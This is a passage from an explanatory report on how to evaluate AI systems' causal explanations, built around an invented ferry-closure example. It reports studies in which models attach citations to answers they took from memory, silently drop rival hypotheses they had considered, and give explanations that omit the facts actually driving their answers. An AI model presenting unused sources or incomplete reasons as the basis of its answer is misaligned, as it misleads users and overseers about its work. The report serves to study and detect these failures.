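- Discriminating tests: it names evidence that could separate the explanations, such as a list of the boats the contractor serviced.
- Calibration: it names a single cause only when the documents establish one.

### Objections to McCormick's argument

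McCormick answers six objections. One is that better-calibrated models will solve the problem. McCormick replies that calibration improves a model's confidence in its predictions, but rival mechanisms can predict the same data. Another objection is that larger models and more data will find the true mechanism. McCormick replies that they will do so only if the new data are of a different kind, such as experimental results.

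McCormick accepts that choosing the simplest explanation that fits often works, but thinks the answer should state that it assumes simplicity and name the alternatives this assumption excludes. An explanation that runs only from the contractor to the closure is simpler than one that also includes staff cuts and storms, but nothing in the six documents suggests that the ferry closed for a simple reason.

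Other critics argue that the standard is too high because useful science often relies on partial evidence. McCormick agrees that such evidence is useful and asks only that people label it as partial. McCormick also concedes that interfaces that encourage a single story partly cause narrative collapse, but wants rules for reporting uncertainty as well as better design.

The remaining objection is that reporting any one of several mechanisms does no harm if they all give the same answer to the question. McCormick accepts this for the question itself, but points out that AI answers tend to add details that vary between the mechanisms. The ferry answer, for example, could have reported only the operator's claim that lost income forced the closure, without saying what caused the loss, but it added that a contractor was to blame.

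### Making an inventory of rivals

An evaluator can measure omissions by listing the rivals before reading the answer. The order matters because a fluent answer can make its own explanation seem like the obvious one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the question, including the contrast, such as why the ferry closed this year rather than last.
2. Read the documents and list every explanation they offer, along with any finding that a cause is unknown.
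3. Record who supports each explanation, and the evidence for and against it.
4. Read the answer. For each explanation that competes with the answer's own, check whether the answer mentions it, describes it fairly and gives a reason for rejecting it or leaving it open.
5. For each missing rival, use the retrieval log and working notes to find out where the system lost it.

The ferry documents contain two entries that compete with the answer:

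| Entry in the inventory | Claim it competes with | Evidence in the documents | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cuts cost the ferry its passengers | Breakdowns drove passengers away | The union says so (document 3) | No |
| The cause of the breakdowns is undetermined | The contractor caused the breakdowns | The regulator reached no conclusion (document 6) | No |

The answer scores 0 of 2. The regulator's finding belongs in the inventory, even though it isn't a rival cause, because it allows for causes other than the contractor. The system had all six documents, so a failed search can't explain either omission. Its notes would show whether it considered the two documents and dropped them.

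An answer should say what a rival explanation is and give a reason if it rejects it. "The union has tried to blame management" mentions the union's position without saying what it is. "The union blames staff cuts, but this is unconvincing" describes the position fairly but gives no reason for rejecting it. If another document showed that passenger numbers fell before the cuts began, the answer could cite that as a reason. Without such a document, it should leave open whether the union is right.

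The documents may also be consistent with explanations that none of them states, for example that falling income led the operator to skimp on maintenance. The evaluator should score these separately, because people can invent many such explanations, and a system that omits one hasn't ignored anything in its sources.

A language model can help draft the list of rival explanations, but it may overlook the same ones as the system being tested. Having two people compile lists independently is a better check. If their lists differ a lot, the score will depend on which list the evaluator uses.

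### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have long worried that analysts settle on one explanation too early. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency, designed an eight-step method to prevent this and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. The method also leaves a record of what the analyst considered.

The method centers on a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst marks whether each piece fits each hypothesis, then sets aside the evidence that fits all of them, because no amount of it can help to choose between them. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

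Here is a matrix for the rise in breakdowns. The last row is an additional piece of evidence, invented for comparison:

| Evidence | The contractor's poor work | Less spending on maintenance | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns rose a month after the contractor started | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Income had been falling since January | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The regulator could not determine the cause | Fits | Fits | Fits |
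| A nearby ferry with another contractor and steady income had the same rise | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |

The first three rows come from the documents, and none of them rules out a hypothesis. An answer that blames the contractor could cite all three as support, and each citation would be accurate. Only the invented row would give an analyst who follows the method a reason to prefer one hypothesis.

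The matrix also doesn't show how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. The timing of the breakdowns slightly favors blaming the contractor, because a rise caused by weather could have come in another month. The timing might multiply the odds that the contractor was to blame by 1.2, compared with 4 for the newspaper article in the earlier example, but the matrix shows only "fits" in both columns.

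### Does the method help human analysts?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method in a randomized experiment with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half of them received a half-day of training in the method and were told to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it, from which the researchers could calculate the most probable answer.

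| Result | Method (%) | No method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36 | 33 |
| Identified all four hypotheses | 92 | 100 |
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92 | 68 |
| Considered how well the evidence discriminated | 80 | 32 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12 | 52 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60 | 4 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64 | 100 |

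The last figure for the untrained group covers only the 16 analysts whose working was clear enough to judge. The trained analysts used more of the evidence and paid more attention to whether it distinguished between rival explanations, but they were hardly more accurate. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

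One likely reason is that the method gives no guidance on how likely each hypothesis is before the evidence is considered. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. These proportions mattered a great deal, but few trained analysts took them into account. Dhami and colleagues also criticize the rule of counting only evidence against a hypothesis, because it discards useful evidence in its favor. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed that rule.

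The experiment provides little evidence about whether the method helps people notice a missing rival explanation, because the task supplied all four hypotheses. The untrained analysts were also told to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which may have given them some of the method's benefit.

The analysts also didn't have to deal with doubtful sources, since the captured man had supposedly taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier evaluations had assumed perfectly accurate evidence, and that the method had received little testing despite its popularity. A matrix is therefore useful for showing which evidence distinguishes between explanations, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on its count of contrary evidence to decide the cause.

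### AI systems that compare explanations

Some newer AI systems build such a matrix from documents. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a language model extracts claims, evidence and assumptions from a set of documents. When the user places two or more claims side by side, the model marks whether each piece of evidence supports or opposes each claim. The program lists first the evidence that best distinguishes between the claims. The user can correct the model's labels or temporarily remove a piece of evidence to see how much depends on it.

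In one demonstration, an analyst compares the claim that the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years with the claim that it can't. The five source reports contain plenty of evidence about dependence on China and plans for new factories. But most of this evidence describes the present situation, which is consistent with both claims, and doesn't show whether the factories will be ready in time. Someone summarizing the same material could easily have turned it into a confident forecast.

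Counting evidence can mislead. In another demonstration, a claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients has 16 pieces of evidence for it and 4 against. But 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, and a large clinical trial found no added benefit in patients.

Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves and showed the program to four professionals, but didn't compare it with other tools. The matrix reveals an omitted rival only if someone enters it as a claim or asks the model to propose alternatives, so an evaluator would still need a list of rival explanations.

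*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can propose good alternative explanations. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from research papers, financial reports, computer failures and accident investigations. The researchers removed the conclusions from each source and asked 15 models to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. An AI judge compared the suggestions in pairs. For cases that allowed several hypotheses, the judge considered how many distinct possibilities the suggestions covered, but it did not automatically favor longer lists.

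Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all received higher average ratings than those taken from the original human-written sources. On accident investigations, however, only Sonnet 4.6's did. The judge's overall ranking of the models closely matched human experts' ranking.

Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a library of 12 analytic techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses. The effect varied widely by model. With the techniques, the share of comparisons Kimi K2.5 won rose from 12% to 21%, while Opus 4.6's share fell from 72% to 57%. The models could choose which techniques to use, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one technique.

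In some of the models' working notes, Zhong and colleagues found a failure they call "candidate compression", in which a model identifies several plausible explanations but submits only a few. This closely resembles the omission of a rival explanation that a system considered and dropped, though the researchers don't report how often it happened.

A model that does well on this benchmark may still omit rival explanations when asked only why an event happened. To check this, an evaluator can use the earlier two-question test but replace the list of causes with an open question about what other explanations the documents contain. A test's scoring can also favor leaving rivals out. In SemEval-2026 Task 12, for example, a system could lose all its points by adding a doubtful cause.

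### Avoiding false balance

A test for omitted rivals can encourage answers that give a weak explanation the same standing as a strong one. If the regulator had traced every breakdown to the wrong fuel filters, an answer that gave half its space to an anonymous claim of sabotage would mislead its readers. The checker therefore uses the inventory to judge whether the answer treats each rival fairly, not to count the words each one gets.

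In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make the right response depend on how the documents relate to each other. They distinguish cases where the documents agree, complement each other, express conflicting opinions, contain outdated information or contain misinformation. An answer should set out both sides of a difference of opinion but correct a false or outdated claim. When a question has one correct answer, their scoring gives credit only if the system states it as its own conclusion, rather than merely quoting it or attributing it to a source.

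That rule would be wrong for the ferry, where the operator and the union are both interested parties and an answer should attribute their claims. An evaluator therefore has to classify the disagreement before scoring the answer. People can do this fairly consistently. Reviewers who sorted the examples for Mishra and colleagues' benchmark into the five types had an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

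Counting the documents on each side is a poor way to weigh a rival explanation. A lawyer who tried GroundWork explained that one Supreme Court ruling can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings, and an immunology researcher gave less weight to papers that had not yet passed peer review. In the ferry case, one finding from a regulator that inspected the boats should count for more than several newspaper articles that only report the order of events.

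A weak rival explanation may need only a clause, such as "the union blames staff cuts but gives no figures", but a strong one should change the conclusion. Given the regulator's finding, the answer can't state as fact that the contractor caused the breakdowns. Mentioning the finding in the last paragraph wouldn't correct that claim in the first paragraph. DeepTRACE's measure of one-sided answers can't detect this problem, because an answer passes if it includes a single opposing sentence.

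An evaluator can test for both faults by varying the strength of the evidence for a rival explanation and keeping the other documents the same. In one version, an anonymous online comment blames staff cuts for the loss of passengers. In another, the union does, and in a third, an independent survey finds that most former passengers left because the cuts had reduced the number of sailings. A system that never mentions the staff cuts is suppressing a rival explanation, at least in the third version, while one that gives them the same prominence in all three isn't weighing the evidence.

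## Did the explanation come from the documents or from memory?

An explanation can be faithful to its sources even if the AI system learned it in training and then cited documents that happen to agree. Such an explanation passes an ordinary citation check, but the system might have given the same answer if the documents had said something else.

It matters whether the explanation came from the documents or from memory because the two may stop agreeing. If the regulator publishes a new finding about the ferry, or the next ferry closes for an unusual reason, a system that answers from memory may keep giving the usual explanation.

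### Citations attached afterward

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) say a citation shows where a statement came from only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Citation checks test only whether the document supports the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can answer from memory and cite a document that names Berlin, and its answer will look the same as if it had taken the fact from the document. The paper calls citing a document for an answer that came from memory "post-rationalization".

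They tested for it in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere built for answering from documents:

1. The model answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copied a few words of a cited statement into a passage that didn't support it.
3. They asked again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that statement.

When the statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

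*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead. Citations moved to relevant but previously uncited passages in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better.

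The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model cited 79 to 90% of these after the change, but it had cited all of them before. It cited 11 to 20% of them for the copied statement itself.

A citation that moves shows that the model chooses citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the Ledger article and then cited carelessly. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites a passage that now contains the words.

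Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the source of an answer more directly. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) alters the activity of individual components to see which ones influence citations. Most evaluators can't do this with a commercial system, but they can change the documents and ask again.

### Removing the document behind a link

In the ferry case, only document 4 says that lost income forced the closure. An evaluator can test whether the answer depends on it:

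1. Save the documents the system read and turn off its search, so that it can't find the claim elsewhere.
2. Ask the question 20 times and count the answers that include the link.
3. Remove document 4 and ask 20 more times.
4. Put it back, remove an unrelated document of similar length, and ask 20 more times.

Suppose the link appears in 18 answers when the model has all the documents, in 3 when document 4 is removed, and in 17 when the unrelated document is removed instead. That would be good evidence that the answer depends on document 4. If the link still appears in 18 answers without document 4, the model may be relying on memory, or it may have inferred the link from the income figures in document 2.

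A second source can hide dependence in the same way. Removing document 1 may not affect the claim about the contractor, because document 5 is a reprint of document 1, so the evaluator has to remove both. An evaluator can try all 64 combinations of six documents, but 60 documents have too many combinations to try.

*Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) uses a coarser version that removes every document the answer cited and, in a separate test, keeps only those documents. If an answer stays the same when the documents it cites are removed, it didn't need them, though it may have needed a document it didn't cite.

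### Changing the stated cause

Changing what a document says is often more informative than removing it, because the document and the model's memory then support different answers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted an answer with the new value as coming from the documents and one with the old value as coming from memory.

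Researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B passages with altered dates. It repeated the false date of 1967 for the first iPhone. But when the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it gave the correct year, 1037, and still cited them. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory included a citation.

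Four small entailment models were close to chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the answering models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That would explain a failure on unaltered documents, but here the cited passages gave a different value from the answer, so the entailment models also missed a plain mismatch.

Removing passages did only slightly better. The researchers took out one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became. Given one answer from memory and one from the documents, this method ranked the one from memory as more suspicious 54 to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

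Asking the question without documents is also insufficient, because it shows which answers a model can produce from memory but not whether it relies on memory when it has documents. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without documents, but when given altered passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

The alteration test can go wrong in several ways. The researchers at first changed the passages but not their titles, so the model could still read the original value in the titles. This inflated the share of answers from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%. The share also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. With the larger changes, the model may be showing good judgment by rejecting an absurd date.

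Answers can also change when only the wording of a question changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked five open models whether the facts of a case violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then asked about a different article. Switching the article changed 31 to 59% of the verdicts, while rewording the original question without changing its meaning changed 14 to 23%. An evaluator who alters a cause therefore also needs a version in which only the wording changes, for comparison.

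For the ferry, the evaluator could change document 4 so that the operator blames a failed safety inspection. If the answer now gives the inspection as the cause, document 4 determined the new answer. It may not have determined the original one, because the original document and the model's memory could both have pointed to lost income, and either might have been enough. If the answer still gives lost income as the cause, the reason may be the model's memory, a headline the evaluator forgot to change, or the income figures in document 2. The answer may also include both the inspection and lost income, since a question about causes, unlike one about a date, can have more than one correct answer.

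### When documents contradict what a model knows

Telling a model to use only the documents doesn't fully stop it from drawing on memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found out what each of six models believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

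Every model did worse on passages that contradicted its beliefs, even when told to ignore those beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its beliefs. When told instead to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% with passages that matched its beliefs but 33.7% with plausible contradictions. So a model can rely too much on memory in one task and too much on the documents in another.

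Repeating a passage made models more likely to follow it, sometimes by as much as adding an explanation did. So a reprint may make an AI system more likely to repeat a claim, even though the reprint adds no evidence.

These conflicts also affect AI judges. In one case, a passage said that people can treat a toothache at home and recommended motor oil. The model's answer followed the passage, and the answer key was "yes", but GPT-4o marked the model's answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. An evaluator who puts a false cause into a document should have a person check the judge's verdicts, since the judge may mark an answer wrong for repeating that cause.

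### Events the model can't remember

The evaluator can also ask about events that happened after the model's training, or that never happened. The evaluator first asks without the documents, to confirm that the model doesn't know the cause, and then asks with them. If only the second answer gives the cause stated in the documents, the model probably got it from them.

Even though no model can remember the invented ferry, any model could use general knowledge to guess that it closed because it lost money. The test works better if the documents give a plausible cause that few people would guess, such as silt that made the harbor too shallow. If the answer still gives lost money as the cause, the model may have relied more on its expectations than on the documents.

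Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used recent events on a larger scale. Their benchmark, CausalProbe 2024, has multiple-choice questions about BBC and *Guardian* articles from January to April 2024, after the training data of the four models they tested had ended. They compared the scores with those on three earlier benchmarks:

| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
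|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.616 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.778 | 0.857 | 0.715 | 0.652 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.948 | 0.814 | 0.897 | 0.732 | 0.671 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.991 | 0.861 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.692 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalled causal knowledge from training. The drop is large, but some of it probably has other causes. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, and for the hard version it made up false cause-and-effect pairs to mislead the models. Every model scored lower on the hard version than on the easy one. Both versions came from the same articles, so the articles' newness can't explain that difference. CausalNet was also new, yet Claude 3 Opus scored 0.933 on it. The researchers suggest this is because ChatGPT wrote CausalNet's text, which may resemble what models saw in training.

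A fairer test would use the same method to write questions about old and new articles. It would also need newer articles, since current models have probably trained on news from early 2024.

### Changing the order of the documents

Changing the order of the documents, the earlier test for one-sided searching, also helps here. If the stated cause changes more than it does in repeated runs with the same order, the documents' position is affecting the answer. If the cause stays the same, the AI may have read carefully or relied on memory, since either would produce a stable answer. The test is therefore better at detecting unreliable reading than at showing where an explanation came from.

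Reordering the documents can reveal more about citations. If document 4 becomes document 1, citations to it should change from 4 to 1. A citation that keeps pointing to whichever document comes first probably reflects position rather than content. Position may also have affected the Heath Ledger experiment, where the copied words always went at the end of a passage.

### Correct links with unrelated reasoning

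A study of Alzheimer's disease shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's causal claims come from memory or from the documents it read. For *Accelerating Causal Network Discovery of Alzheimer's Disease Biomarkers*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 200 highly cited papers from 2000 to 2025. They gave passages from these papers to four open models and had them infer which of six groups of biological markers, such as tau protein and brain inflammation, caused one another or cognitive decline. A clinician drew the reference network, and an entailment checker tested whether the passages supported the models' step-by-step reasoning.

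The larger models' reasoning matched the passages less often, but Zhou and colleagues judged these models' networks to be of comparable quality. They suggest that the larger models either relied more on internal knowledge or didn't reach their answers through the reasoning they wrote down. The checker could also have missed support for more complex reasoning.

The evidence is indirect because the study compares whole networks rather than the reasoning behind each correct link. The networks also weren't very accurate, with precision and F1 scores below 0.5. Llama 3 8B's reasoning matched the passages best, but its F1 score was 0.48 without documents and at most 0.46 with them, so even a close match between reasoning and text didn't prove that the documents were needed.

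### Comparing real influences with stated ones

The measure that Matton and colleagues illustrated with the nursing example takes four steps to calculate:

1. A second language model lists the separate facts in a question, such as a patient's age or test results.
2. It rewrites the question many times, changing or removing one fact each time.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
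4. The researchers compare how much each fact shifts the answers with how often the explanations give it as a reason.

They measure the shift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a change has no effect. If p is the share of answers that choose an option before the change, and q is the share after it, then:

shift = sum over the options of q × ln(q ÷ p)

In the nursing example, the 54-year-old's share of the choices rose from 26% to 70% when the genders were swapped, and the 26-year-old's fell from 74% to 30%. The shift is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74), or about 0.42. The full method also pools results from similar questions, because 50 answers give a noisy estimate.

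On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation between a fact's real influence on the answers and the influence stated in the model's explanations was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing her mental state on arrival shifted Claude's answers more than removing any other fact. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

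An answer of "undetermined" can also have an unstated reason. One question was which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was incompetent. The GPT models nearly always declined to choose, citing ambiguous evidence. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who had asked for help, so ambiguity was not the only reason they had declined.

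This method would need several changes to work on whole documents. The evaluator would have to change a fact everywhere it appears without altering the others, which is difficult when facts are connected. For example, if the evaluator removes the breakdowns from the ferry documents, the regulator's investigation of them no longer makes sense. The researchers acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on correlated facts, and suggest changing several at once.

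The method also assumes multiple-choice answers. For written explanations, someone would have to sort the answers into fixed categories, such as "contractor", "staff cuts" and "undetermined", and allow for answers that name more than one cause. A fact should count as a stated influence only when the answer uses it as a reason, since a report may mention many facts that play no part in its argument.

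Cost is another obstacle. Testing ten facts with one alternative each requires 11 sets of documents, including the original. At 50 reports per set, a single question requires 550 reports. An evaluator with a smaller budget could test only the two or three facts that the main causal links depend on.
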